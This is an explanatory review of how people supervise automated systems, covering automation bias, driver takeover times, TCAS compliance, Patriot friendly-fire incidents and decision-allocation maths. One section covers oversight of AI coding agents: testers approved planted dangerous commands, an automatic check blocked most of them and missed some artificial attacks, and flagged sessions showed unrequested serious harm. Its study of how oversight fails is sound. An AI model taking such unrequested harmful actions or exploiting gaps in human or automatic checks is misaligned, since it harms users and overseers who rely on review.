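Writing about chemical plants and similar industries, Bainbridge (1983) observed in the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Supervising an automatic system and stepping in are both harder than they sound. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. Bainbridge noted that many supervisors of her day had once done the work manually, and worried that later generations would lack those skills.

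Watching an automatic system is also hard, since vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

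Bainbridge concluded that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators can handle slower failures if they practise often. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

### Why do supervisors miss failures?

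Supervisors can fail because they lose track of the situation, check too little, trust the machine over the evidence, or forget how to do the job. These problems have different remedies.

#### Loss of awareness

Someone who is not controlling a process has no up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge reports that control-room operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The driver of an automated car has only seconds to do this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took over after an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. The drivers probably spent part of the extra 0.9 seconds working out where the other vehicles were, although heavy traffic also makes it harder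 to choose a manoeuvre.

#### Complacency

Complacency means checking a system too little because it has worked well so far. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes where they fixed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

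A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. They caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when they did a faultless task in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

#### Automation bias

People can also check the evidence and still follow the machine. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid diagnosed faults for 42 of them. After at least 18 correct diagnoses, it gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed it, although the researchers had warned them to check. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

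Complacency explains only seven of the 18 errors. The other 11 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. As a group, the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had spent less time on each reading than those who rejected it, so some had apparently looked at the readings without taking them in. A rule that supervisors must open the evidence before they approve a decision would not have prevented those 11 errors.

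Newer AI tools present their own evidence, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions, then showed them an AI tool's answers with citations and let them change their own. When the doctor was right and the tool was wrong, doctors who thought no citation supported the tool's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. Some may have judged the citations supportive because the tool's answer had already persuaded them, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

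Experience only partly protects people from following an automatic system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. However, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, an error rate that few hospitals would accept.

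When people wrongly follow an automatic system, time pressure may make their errors larger but not more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with advice from an AI. They replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

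A person who agrees with a wrong machine may have been wrong without it too. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its error in 93. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologists had also been wrong without the AI. They abandoned a correct diagnosis in only 12, while 477 readings went from wrong to right.

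#### Loss of skill

Skills fade when people stop using them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the tool, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

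Manzey and colleagues saw a weaker sign of the same problem within one day. One version of their aid both diagnosed faults and repaired them. When the researchers took it away, the students who had used it controlled the system slightly worse than they had at the start, while students whose aids had left the repairs to them had improved with practice.

### How long does a driver need to take over?

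Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film, but require them to take over when the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on this handover. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, so it doesn't include the time the driver then needs to avoid a hazard. That first action is usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

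A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four car manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. Those drivers were probably test drivers watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. Takeover times cannot be negative, but some are very long, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. If the mean is 2.72 seconds and the logarithm of takeover time follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, a time budget of 2.72 seconds would be too short for 38% of drivers. Seven seconds, a budget that many experiments have used, would still be too short for 3%. A designer who ignored the tail and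 assumed that the times themselves followed a normal curve with the same mean and spread would expect only 0.8% of drivers to need more than seven seconds, about a quarter of the actual share.

#### Why can a budget be too short or too long?

Drivers respond faster when they have less time, but this does not make up for a short budget. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues at 60 km/h:

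| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 11.9 seconds |

With three seconds to take over, the average driver started to act only just before the deadline. Drivers in such a hurry also tend to brake or steer too sharply, before they have understood what is around them, so a short takeover time can be a sign of a bad takeover.

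Very long time budgets cause milder problems. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Early handovers are also inefficient and can be annoying. One study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Preferences differ, though, and older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Liang and colleagues sketch an upside-down U, in which results improve as the time budget grows and then slowly decline. The curve combines safety with comfort, and they have not fitted it to data. The studies they cite suggest that safety mostly levels off instead of getting worse, so a designer who is unsure should generally allow too much time rather than too little.

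Researchers have proposed that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over in the current situation, then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 290 metres in those 8.65 seconds. It may well have data on roadworks that far ahead, but it cannot predict that a lorry is about to drop its load. The driver cannot serve as a backup for such sudden dangers, so the car has to brake or steer by itself.

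### When the machine advises and the pilot acts

The collision-avoidance system in airliners, called TCAS, first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If one crew does the opposite of its advisory while the other complies, the aircraft may move closer together.

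On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. According to the aviation journalist Learmount, its pilots obeyed within seven seconds. The onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) then issued a command to climb, but they kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated the instruction to descend.

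TCAS had meanwhile issued an instruction to the Boeing's crew to descend. The BFU's official *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows that the captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and began to descend. The crew told the controller about the descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the instruction, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

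The Tupolev's crew had half a minute to choose between two contradictory instructions. BFU, the German accident investigator, found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the Swiss air traffic control company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that a TCAS advisory takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

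#### Do pilots follow the advice now?

Pilots often do not follow the rule, even though it is clear. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded to advisories. They classed only 38% of advisories as followed, and in 58% the aircraft either did not follow the advisory or went the opposite way. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%. About half of the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

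Some of these pilots responded late rather than not at all, because compliance was markedly higher 12 seconds after the advisory. The result also depends on how strictly compliance is defined. In the simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they did what the advisory required for 96.6% of its duration. Eurocontrol concedes that its radar study cannot directly measure the effect on safety.

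Pilots' own reports are more favourable than the radar data. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* surveyed 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of advisories. The main reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. But people judge closing speed badly at a distance, and they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Pilots may also not realise that they responded too slowly or too gently, which could explain part of the gap.

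Airlines could let the autopilot carry out TCAS advisories, and Airbus offers a function that does this. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic advisories increased full compliance but greatly reduced the time in compliance during a "crossing climb", in which an aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Pilots may have overridden the manoeuvre because it seemed to take them towards the danger. The function also cannot help when TCAS is off. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, found that some aircraft fly over Europe every day with the system out of service or set to give only traffic warnings.

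### When the machine acts unless someone stops it

The American Patriot air-defence system can identify a target and fire at it automatically unless its crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not get through. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. Because the crew themselves decided to fire, the accident is clearer evidence of automation bias than of the danger of relying on a veto.

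The second accident, on 2 April, is a better example of that danger. A Patriot unit fired at what appeared to be a ballistic missile and hit an American F/A-18. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired without a further order.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile, and a crew that trusted every alarm would usually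 have been wrong.

A veto protects people only if someone notices the error, doubts the machine and stops it before the deadline. Having a veto might still make supervisors more attentive. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people whose automated aid would act unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses than a comparison group did, and coped better when the aid stopped working altogether. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret.

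Designers can also limit this arrangement to decisions that are safe to get wrong. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can start a task and leave the controller to veto it, but only if the task is not critical. Controllers keep sole responsibility for preventing collisions. The paper does not test whether this design improves performance.

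### Do people read what AI agents ask them to approve?

Many AI coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The agent waits until the user agrees, so the user can take as long as they like to decide, but the requests come so often that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to use the coding agent Claude Code, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the program replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and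 about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate did not change.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, but ordinary users also approve 97% of requests. Assuming they refuse 3% of safe commands and would catch 13.6% of dangerous ones, their *d*′ is about 0.8, which means they distinguish the two poorly. With a neutral threshold, they would catch about two-thirds of the dangerous commands but also refuse about a third of the safe ones, which would make the agent almost unusable. Users therefore need to examine commands more closely as well as be more suspicious, and they are unlikely to do that hundreds of times a day.

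Anthropic sells the product it tested, and its comparison does not include how often the automatic check blocks safe commands. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In tests with artificial attacks, the automatic check missed 7% even after Anthropic had improved it, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

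People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. They may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones, but they are evidently reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that much of the problem comes from how developers design agents, because users have to pursue their own goal and judge the safety of every step at the same time. There is little evidence yet from ordinary work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is theory or controlled studies of artificial tasks.

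### Does training help supervisors?

People learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being told that it can. Manzey and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, people whose automated aid had never failed during training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. In their own second experiment, the aid's failures had a stronger effect than a period in which it worked reliably.

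Trainers should create such failures in a simulator. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often in real operation would lead operators to distrust it. Training also has to continue, because the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to lose their caution after a single faultless task. After they saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of this improvement.

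Pritchett and Fleming found their training programme for pilots effective. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airline association, recommend regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that pilots do not know about in advance. Many pilots do not get enough of this training. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers the less common advisories, such as crossing climbs, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots who had failed to follow an advisory said they had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

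Skill at the job seems to matter more than experience with the machine. Among the programmers, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still supports Bainbridge's concern, because people who leave all the work to the machine may lose the skill they need to supervise it.

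### Is a person with an AI better than either alone?

A person with an AI usually does better than the person alone, but often worse than the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with an AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without one. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

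The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024 across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People and AI working together scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the result depended on which partner was stronger. The combination scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the better partner when the person was stronger, and 0.54 lower when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that combinations did worse than the better partner on decisions but better when the task was to create something, and that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023.

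In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People lowered the accuracy by overruling the AI in the wrong cases.

The experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how this happens. The doctors were right in 70.8% of their 736 answers before they saw the tool's advice and 82.6% afterwards. But the published counts imply that the tool alone was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors avoided 31 of its errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the tool was right. On average, overruling a machine helps only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree.

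Medical trials suggest the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials, published between 2024 and 2026, in which doctors using an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In one, the doctors scored higher with the AI than without it but took longer, which would be a serious drawback in an emergency.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the human-AI combination. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the results, so good luck raises its score somewhat on average, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 analysis came from comparisons that included the AI alone, and the results varied greatly. Few of the experiments resemble an emergency with a deadline of seconds, where a supervisor would have less chance to correct the machine.

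Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The result fits the evidence from aircraft and coding agents, where people struggle most when they have to re-check the machine's decisions at the machine's pace.

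## How can one calculate whether a person or a machine should decide?

If nobody can check a machine's decisions as it makes them, a designer has to choose in advance whether the machine or a person will decide. One way is to calculate the average harm each one's errors would cause. In the example below, the answer depends mostly on how much time there is to decide, and training people to judge better changes it only within a narrow range of deadlines.

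### Comparing the cost of errors

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a criterion based on expected value, the average result over many cases. It requires the base rate, the miss and false-alarm rates of the person and the machine, and the losses caused by their errors.

Let *p* be the base rate, *C*M the cost of a miss and *C*F the cost of a false alarm, both compared with a correct decision. The person has a miss rate *m*H and a false-alarm rate *f*H, and the machine has *m*A and *f*A. The average cost per case is then

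person: *p*·*C*M·*m*H + (1 − *p*)·*C*F·*f*H

machine: *p*·*C*M·*m*A + (1 − *p*)·*C*F·*f*A

The machine is the better choice if its total is lower, which means that

*p*·*C*M·(*m*H − *m*A) > (1 − *p*)·*C*F·(*f*A − *f*H)

The left side is the benefit of the extra dangers the machine catches, and the right side is the harm from its extra false alarms. If the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is the better choice however harmful each kind is. The harms and the base rate matter only when either the person or the machine misses fewer dangers and the other raises fewer false alarms.

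Suppose a machine misses 5% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 3% of safe cases, while a person raises one in only 1%. One case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. In 10,000 cases, there are 10 dangers, and the machine raises about 300 false alarms to the person's 100. The 200 extra false alarms are as bad as two misses, so the machine is the better choice only if it catches over two more dangers than the person. Since the machine misses 0.5 of the 10 dangers on average, the person would have to miss more than 2.5, or about 25%.

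### Adding the deadline

A person can miss a danger by responding too late or by responding in time but judging wrongly. If *L* is the chance of being late and *w* is the chance of a wrong judgement when there is enough time, the miss rate is

*m*H = *L* + (1 − *L*)·*w*

Suppose the person's median response time is 2.5 seconds and the logarithm of the response time follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Like the takeover times of real drivers, these times have a long tail on the slow side. For a time budget of *T* seconds,

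*L* = 1 − Φ(ln(*T*/2.5)/0.5)

where Φ is the normal-curve conversion used earlier. Let the person judge 10% of dangers wrongly before training and 5% after it.

| Time budget | Chance of being late | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 67% | 71% | 69% | Machine |
| 3 seconds | 36% | 42% | 39% | Machine |
| 4 seconds | 17% | 26% | 21% | Machine before training, person after |
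| 5 seconds | 8% | 17% | 13% | Person |

Halving the person's errors of judgement changes whether the person or the machine should decide only when the time available is between about 3.7 and 4.1 seconds. With less time, the machine is still the better choice because the person is late too often. With more time, the person is already the better choice, although training still prevents some misses.

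If a designer is unsure which side of the limit a case falls on, the choice matters little because the two costs are nearly equal there. A wrong choice matters more further from the limit. With two seconds available, for example, the cost of leaving the decision to the person is more than twice that of leaving it to the machine.

Training that speeds up the response moves the limit much further:

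| Training achieves | Person is better from |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 seconds |
| Half as many errors of judgement | 3.7 seconds |
| No errors of judgement at all | 3.5 seconds |
| Fewer very slow responses (standard deviation 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 3.3 seconds |
| A median response of 2 seconds instead of 2.5 | 3.2 seconds |
| A median response of 2 seconds and half as many errors of judgement | 3.0 seconds |

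Even perfect judgement helps less here than responding half a second sooner. The trials with police officers and emergency doctors did not measure response times on the job, so we cannot tell from them how far such courses would move the limit.

The example assumes that people respond no faster when they have less time. Real drivers do hurry, so they would be late less often than in the table, but their judgement would probably also be worse.

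### What if the time budget varies?

The same emergency can leave more time to respond on one day than on another. Sherry and Bashatah (2025), in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, therefore compare the whole range of times available with the whole range of times people need. They calculate how often the person finishes too late, and suggest approving a design only if this happens in less than 0.1% of cases.

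A person does worse when the time budget varies. If the budget in the example has a median of five seconds but varies as much as the response time does, the person is late in 16% of cases instead of 8%, and before training misses about 25% of dangers. This turns the person's clear advantage at a fixed five seconds into a tie with the machine. Even with a fixed budget, the person would need almost 12 seconds to be late in only 0.1% of cases. That standard is far stricter than comparing the harm from each one's errors, where a person who is often late can still be the better choice if the machine's false alarms would be worse.

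Sherry and Bashatah also doubt the response times that aircraft designers assume. US guidance for flight tests has the test pilot wait one second to represent noticing a malfunction and three seconds to represent reacting to it, for the same total of four seconds that Boeing assumed for MCAS. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three seconds to a document from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Pilots today have less reason to watch a reliable autopilot so closely.

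Some dangers leave too little time for any person to respond. Sherry and Bashatah examined crashes of cars with automated features, including 10 rear-end crashes with usable data. In seven, the driver could not have stopped in time, because the car would have had to slow at more than 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. In the other three, harder braking would have prevented the crash. The sample is small and leaves out every case in which a driver intervened successfully. A machine could have prevented the seven crashes only by detecting the danger earlier or reacting faster, because its braking has the same physical limits.

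### Who should abort a takeoff?

The time available to decide also varies during a takeoff. If an engine fails just before V1, the highest speed at which the pilots can safely begin to stop, they have only a second or two to choose whether to abort.

Inagaki described this decision with a probability model. In the model, a sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure, but some alerts are false. The pilot may interpret the alert correctly, but may also misinterpret it or hesitate, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that depend on the situation. Inagaki then calculated the expected loss after an alert, both with a pilot in charge and with a computer in charge.

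In a 2000 paper, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The proof supports leaving it to the pilot at low speed and to the computer close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 20% of alerts are false and that the computer stops the aircraft at every alert. If an unnecessary stop does 1 unit of harm, the computer's errors do an average of 0.2 units of harm per alert. A pilot with plenty of time recognises half of the false alerts and stops for every real failure, which reduces the average to 0.1. But near V1, a pilot who hesitates may brake too late and overrun the runway. If an overrun does 50 units of harm, a 1-in-500 chance of one would cancel the pilot's advantage. At low speed, the same hesitation does little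 harm because plenty of runway is left.

#### Telling the pilot what to do

An alternative to automating the decision is to make the alert easier to use. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it using the aircraft's speed and can make a mistake. Inagaki's analysis implies that if pilots are to keep the decision throughout the takeoff, the display should show directly whether to go or abort.

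Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that a "Go" or "Abort" message was more effective than an "Engine Failure" caution. But the advice can go out of date within a second. "Abort" is correct just before V1 but wrong just after it, so a pilot who responds slowly may follow a message that no longer applies. Inagaki and colleagues argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the system and their confidence in themselves, and proposed a display that shows how soon the advice will expire.

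Inagaki reports that in experiments by the same team, people whose displays showed better messages still decided less accurately than when authority could pass between them and the computer. This supports the mathematical result, at least for engine failures.

Crews who abort a takeoff at high speed usually do so for reasons other than engine failure. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new*, an article from a network of people who work in flight operations, lists four reasons to abort at high speed: engine failure, engine fire, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and an unsafe condition. The last is difficult for pilots because they have to judge whether the aircraft can still fly. A computer that monitored only the engines would leave most high-speed abort decisions to the pilots.

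#### A computer that watches the whole takeoff

*Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management* (Balachandran and Atkins, 2017) describes software that decides whether the pilot or the machine should control the aircraft during takeoff. It divides a takeoff into 76,800 possible states, each a combination of factors such as speed, position on the runway, pitch, thrust and who is in control. Simulated takeoffs provide the probability of moving from each state to any other. The software assigns penalties to dangerous states and to unnecessary takeovers. It then calculates in advance, for every state, whether keeping or switching control has the lower expected penalty, so during the takeoff it only has to look up the answer.

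They tested the design on a real accident. On 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes into the flight computer instead of 362.9 tonnes, so the engines produced too little thrust. The aircraft struck its tail and ran past the end of the runway before it climbed away, and it later landed safely. In a simulation of the same takeoff, the software took control when the aircraft had covered too much runway for its speed, and stopped it well before the end. The crew had not noticed the problem in time, so a system that waited for their request would not have helped.

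This demonstration does not show that the software would make takeoffs safer overall, because Balachandran and Atkins set up the simulations so that the aircraft was more likely to enter a dangerous state under the pilot's control. They also assumed that every sensor worked, and they acknowledge that a faulty instrument could make the automatic controller useless.

### Should the machine warn or act?

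A machine can also warn the person and leave the action to them. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two options for a driver who has not noticed that the car ahead is braking hard. If the machine acts, it prevents the accident with a probability of

P(recognises the danger) × P(recognises that the driver is not braking)

If the system only warns the driver, one must also multiply the product of the first two probabilities by the probability that the driver responds in time. Suppose the first two probabilities are 95% and 98%, and drivers respond in time to 60% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 93% of the accidents, and warnings prevent 56%.

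Both systems make the same number of mistakes, but false braking is worse than a false warning because another car may run into the back. The expected-cost criterion can weigh this risk against the accidents prevented. The base rate, cost ratio and machine error rates from the first example can be applied to a driver who is not braking. Even if a false warning does no harm, automatic braking is then better than a warning unless drivers respond in time to more than about 68% of warnings.

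### Letting control change hands

Inagaki's answer to the takeoff problem is an example of adaptive allocation, in which control passes between the person and the machine as the situation changes, according to rules that the designers set in advance. Inagaki describes three kinds of trigger:

- A critical event, such as an engine failure near V1 or the imminent ground collision that triggers Auto GCAS. This is the simplest trigger to build, but it ignores differences between people.
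- A measurement of the person, such as heart rate, pupil size or performance. This suits individuals better, but the machine may notice a problem only after performance has dropped, and some people dislike constant monitoring.
- A model that predicts when the person will have too much to do. It could act earlier, if anyone can build a model that is accurate enough.

The person could also decide when to hand over control. Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive systems, objected in 1988 that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. In a 1991 experiment, however, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to automate another task. In later experiments, tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they should have, and automatic switching worked better when the workload changed suddenly. This evidence favours an automatic trigger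 in emergencies, which are sudden.

#### The costs of switching

Switching often between manual and automatic control can do harm. In an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, control of a tracking task alternated between the two every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

People may also lose track of what the machine is doing. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, unintentionally selected the mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot knew the mode was active but did not cancel it correctly, and pushed the nose down to try to land. The autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and countered it. Either the pilot or the autopilot could have flown the aircraft alone, but their opposing inputs made it uncontrollable, and it stalled and crashed.

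To reduce such surprises, Inagaki and two colleagues suggested adding a level of automation between levels 6 and 7 of the scale introduced earlier. At "level 6.5", the machine tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, without allowing time for a veto (Inagaki, 2005, *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*). This suits emergencies when there is too little time for a veto but a person still needs to understand what is happening.

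People also resent some takeovers more than others. In driving-simulator experiments reported by Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers readily accepted a computer that braked when they had failed to. They were less willing to accept one that stopped them from changing lanes, although blocking the lane change prevented more accidents than a warning did. A system that only stiffened the steering wheel, so that the driver could still turn it, would prevent fewer accidents, but drivers might be less inclined to switch it off.

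The best division of control can also depend on what the designer measures. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated how nuclear power station operators would respond to a broken steam generator tube. Level 6, where the person has limited time to veto the machine's action, had the fastest average completion time. But level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person, put the least mental load on the operator.

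In a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. They also found, from limited research, that it helped operators recognise and recover from its failures. Designers have few detailed guidelines to follow.

### Where can the calculation go wrong?

#### Nobody knows the base rate

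The expected-cost criterion is very sensitive to how rare the danger is. The table changes only the base rate from the first example.

| Dangerous cases | Machine is better if the person misses more than | Person is better before training | Person is better after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | Never | From 6.9 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% | From 4.1 seconds | From 3.7 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | Impossible | Always | Always |

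When only one case in 10,000 is dangerous, the machine's extra false alarms do more harm than the machine could prevent, even if the person missed every danger. For rare emergencies, an estimate of the base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10.

Machines may still be suitable for very rare dangers, because the designer can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms. If the machine gave no more false alarms than the person and missed fewer dangers, it would be the better choice at any base rate. A fair comparison therefore uses the machine at the best threshold for the given base rate.

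It is also unclear what counts as one case. Counting a driver's cases per second, per junction or per journey would give enormously different base rates. Inagaki's model avoids this difficulty by starting from the alert, so the designer needs to know only what share of alerts are real, which is about 3% in the first example. An organisation can estimate this share by investigating its alerts, but it learns nothing that way about dangers that caused no alert.

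#### People disagree about costs

Two people can agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether the person or the machine should decide, because one considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the other 200 times. In the example with an untrained person and two seconds to decide, the machine is better if a miss is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. With five seconds, the machine is better only if a miss is more than about 160 times as bad. Calculating this break-even ratio is often more useful than trying to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is. Someone who is sure that a miss is at least 50 times as bad can already choose the machine in the two-second case.

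The errors may also harm different people. If a police officer mistakes a phone for a gun, the false alarm harms a citizen, whereas missing a real gun may harm the officer. Adding the two harms together hides the question of how much each person's safety should count. A person can decide this case by case, but a machine that acts by itself applies the relative weights its designers chose.

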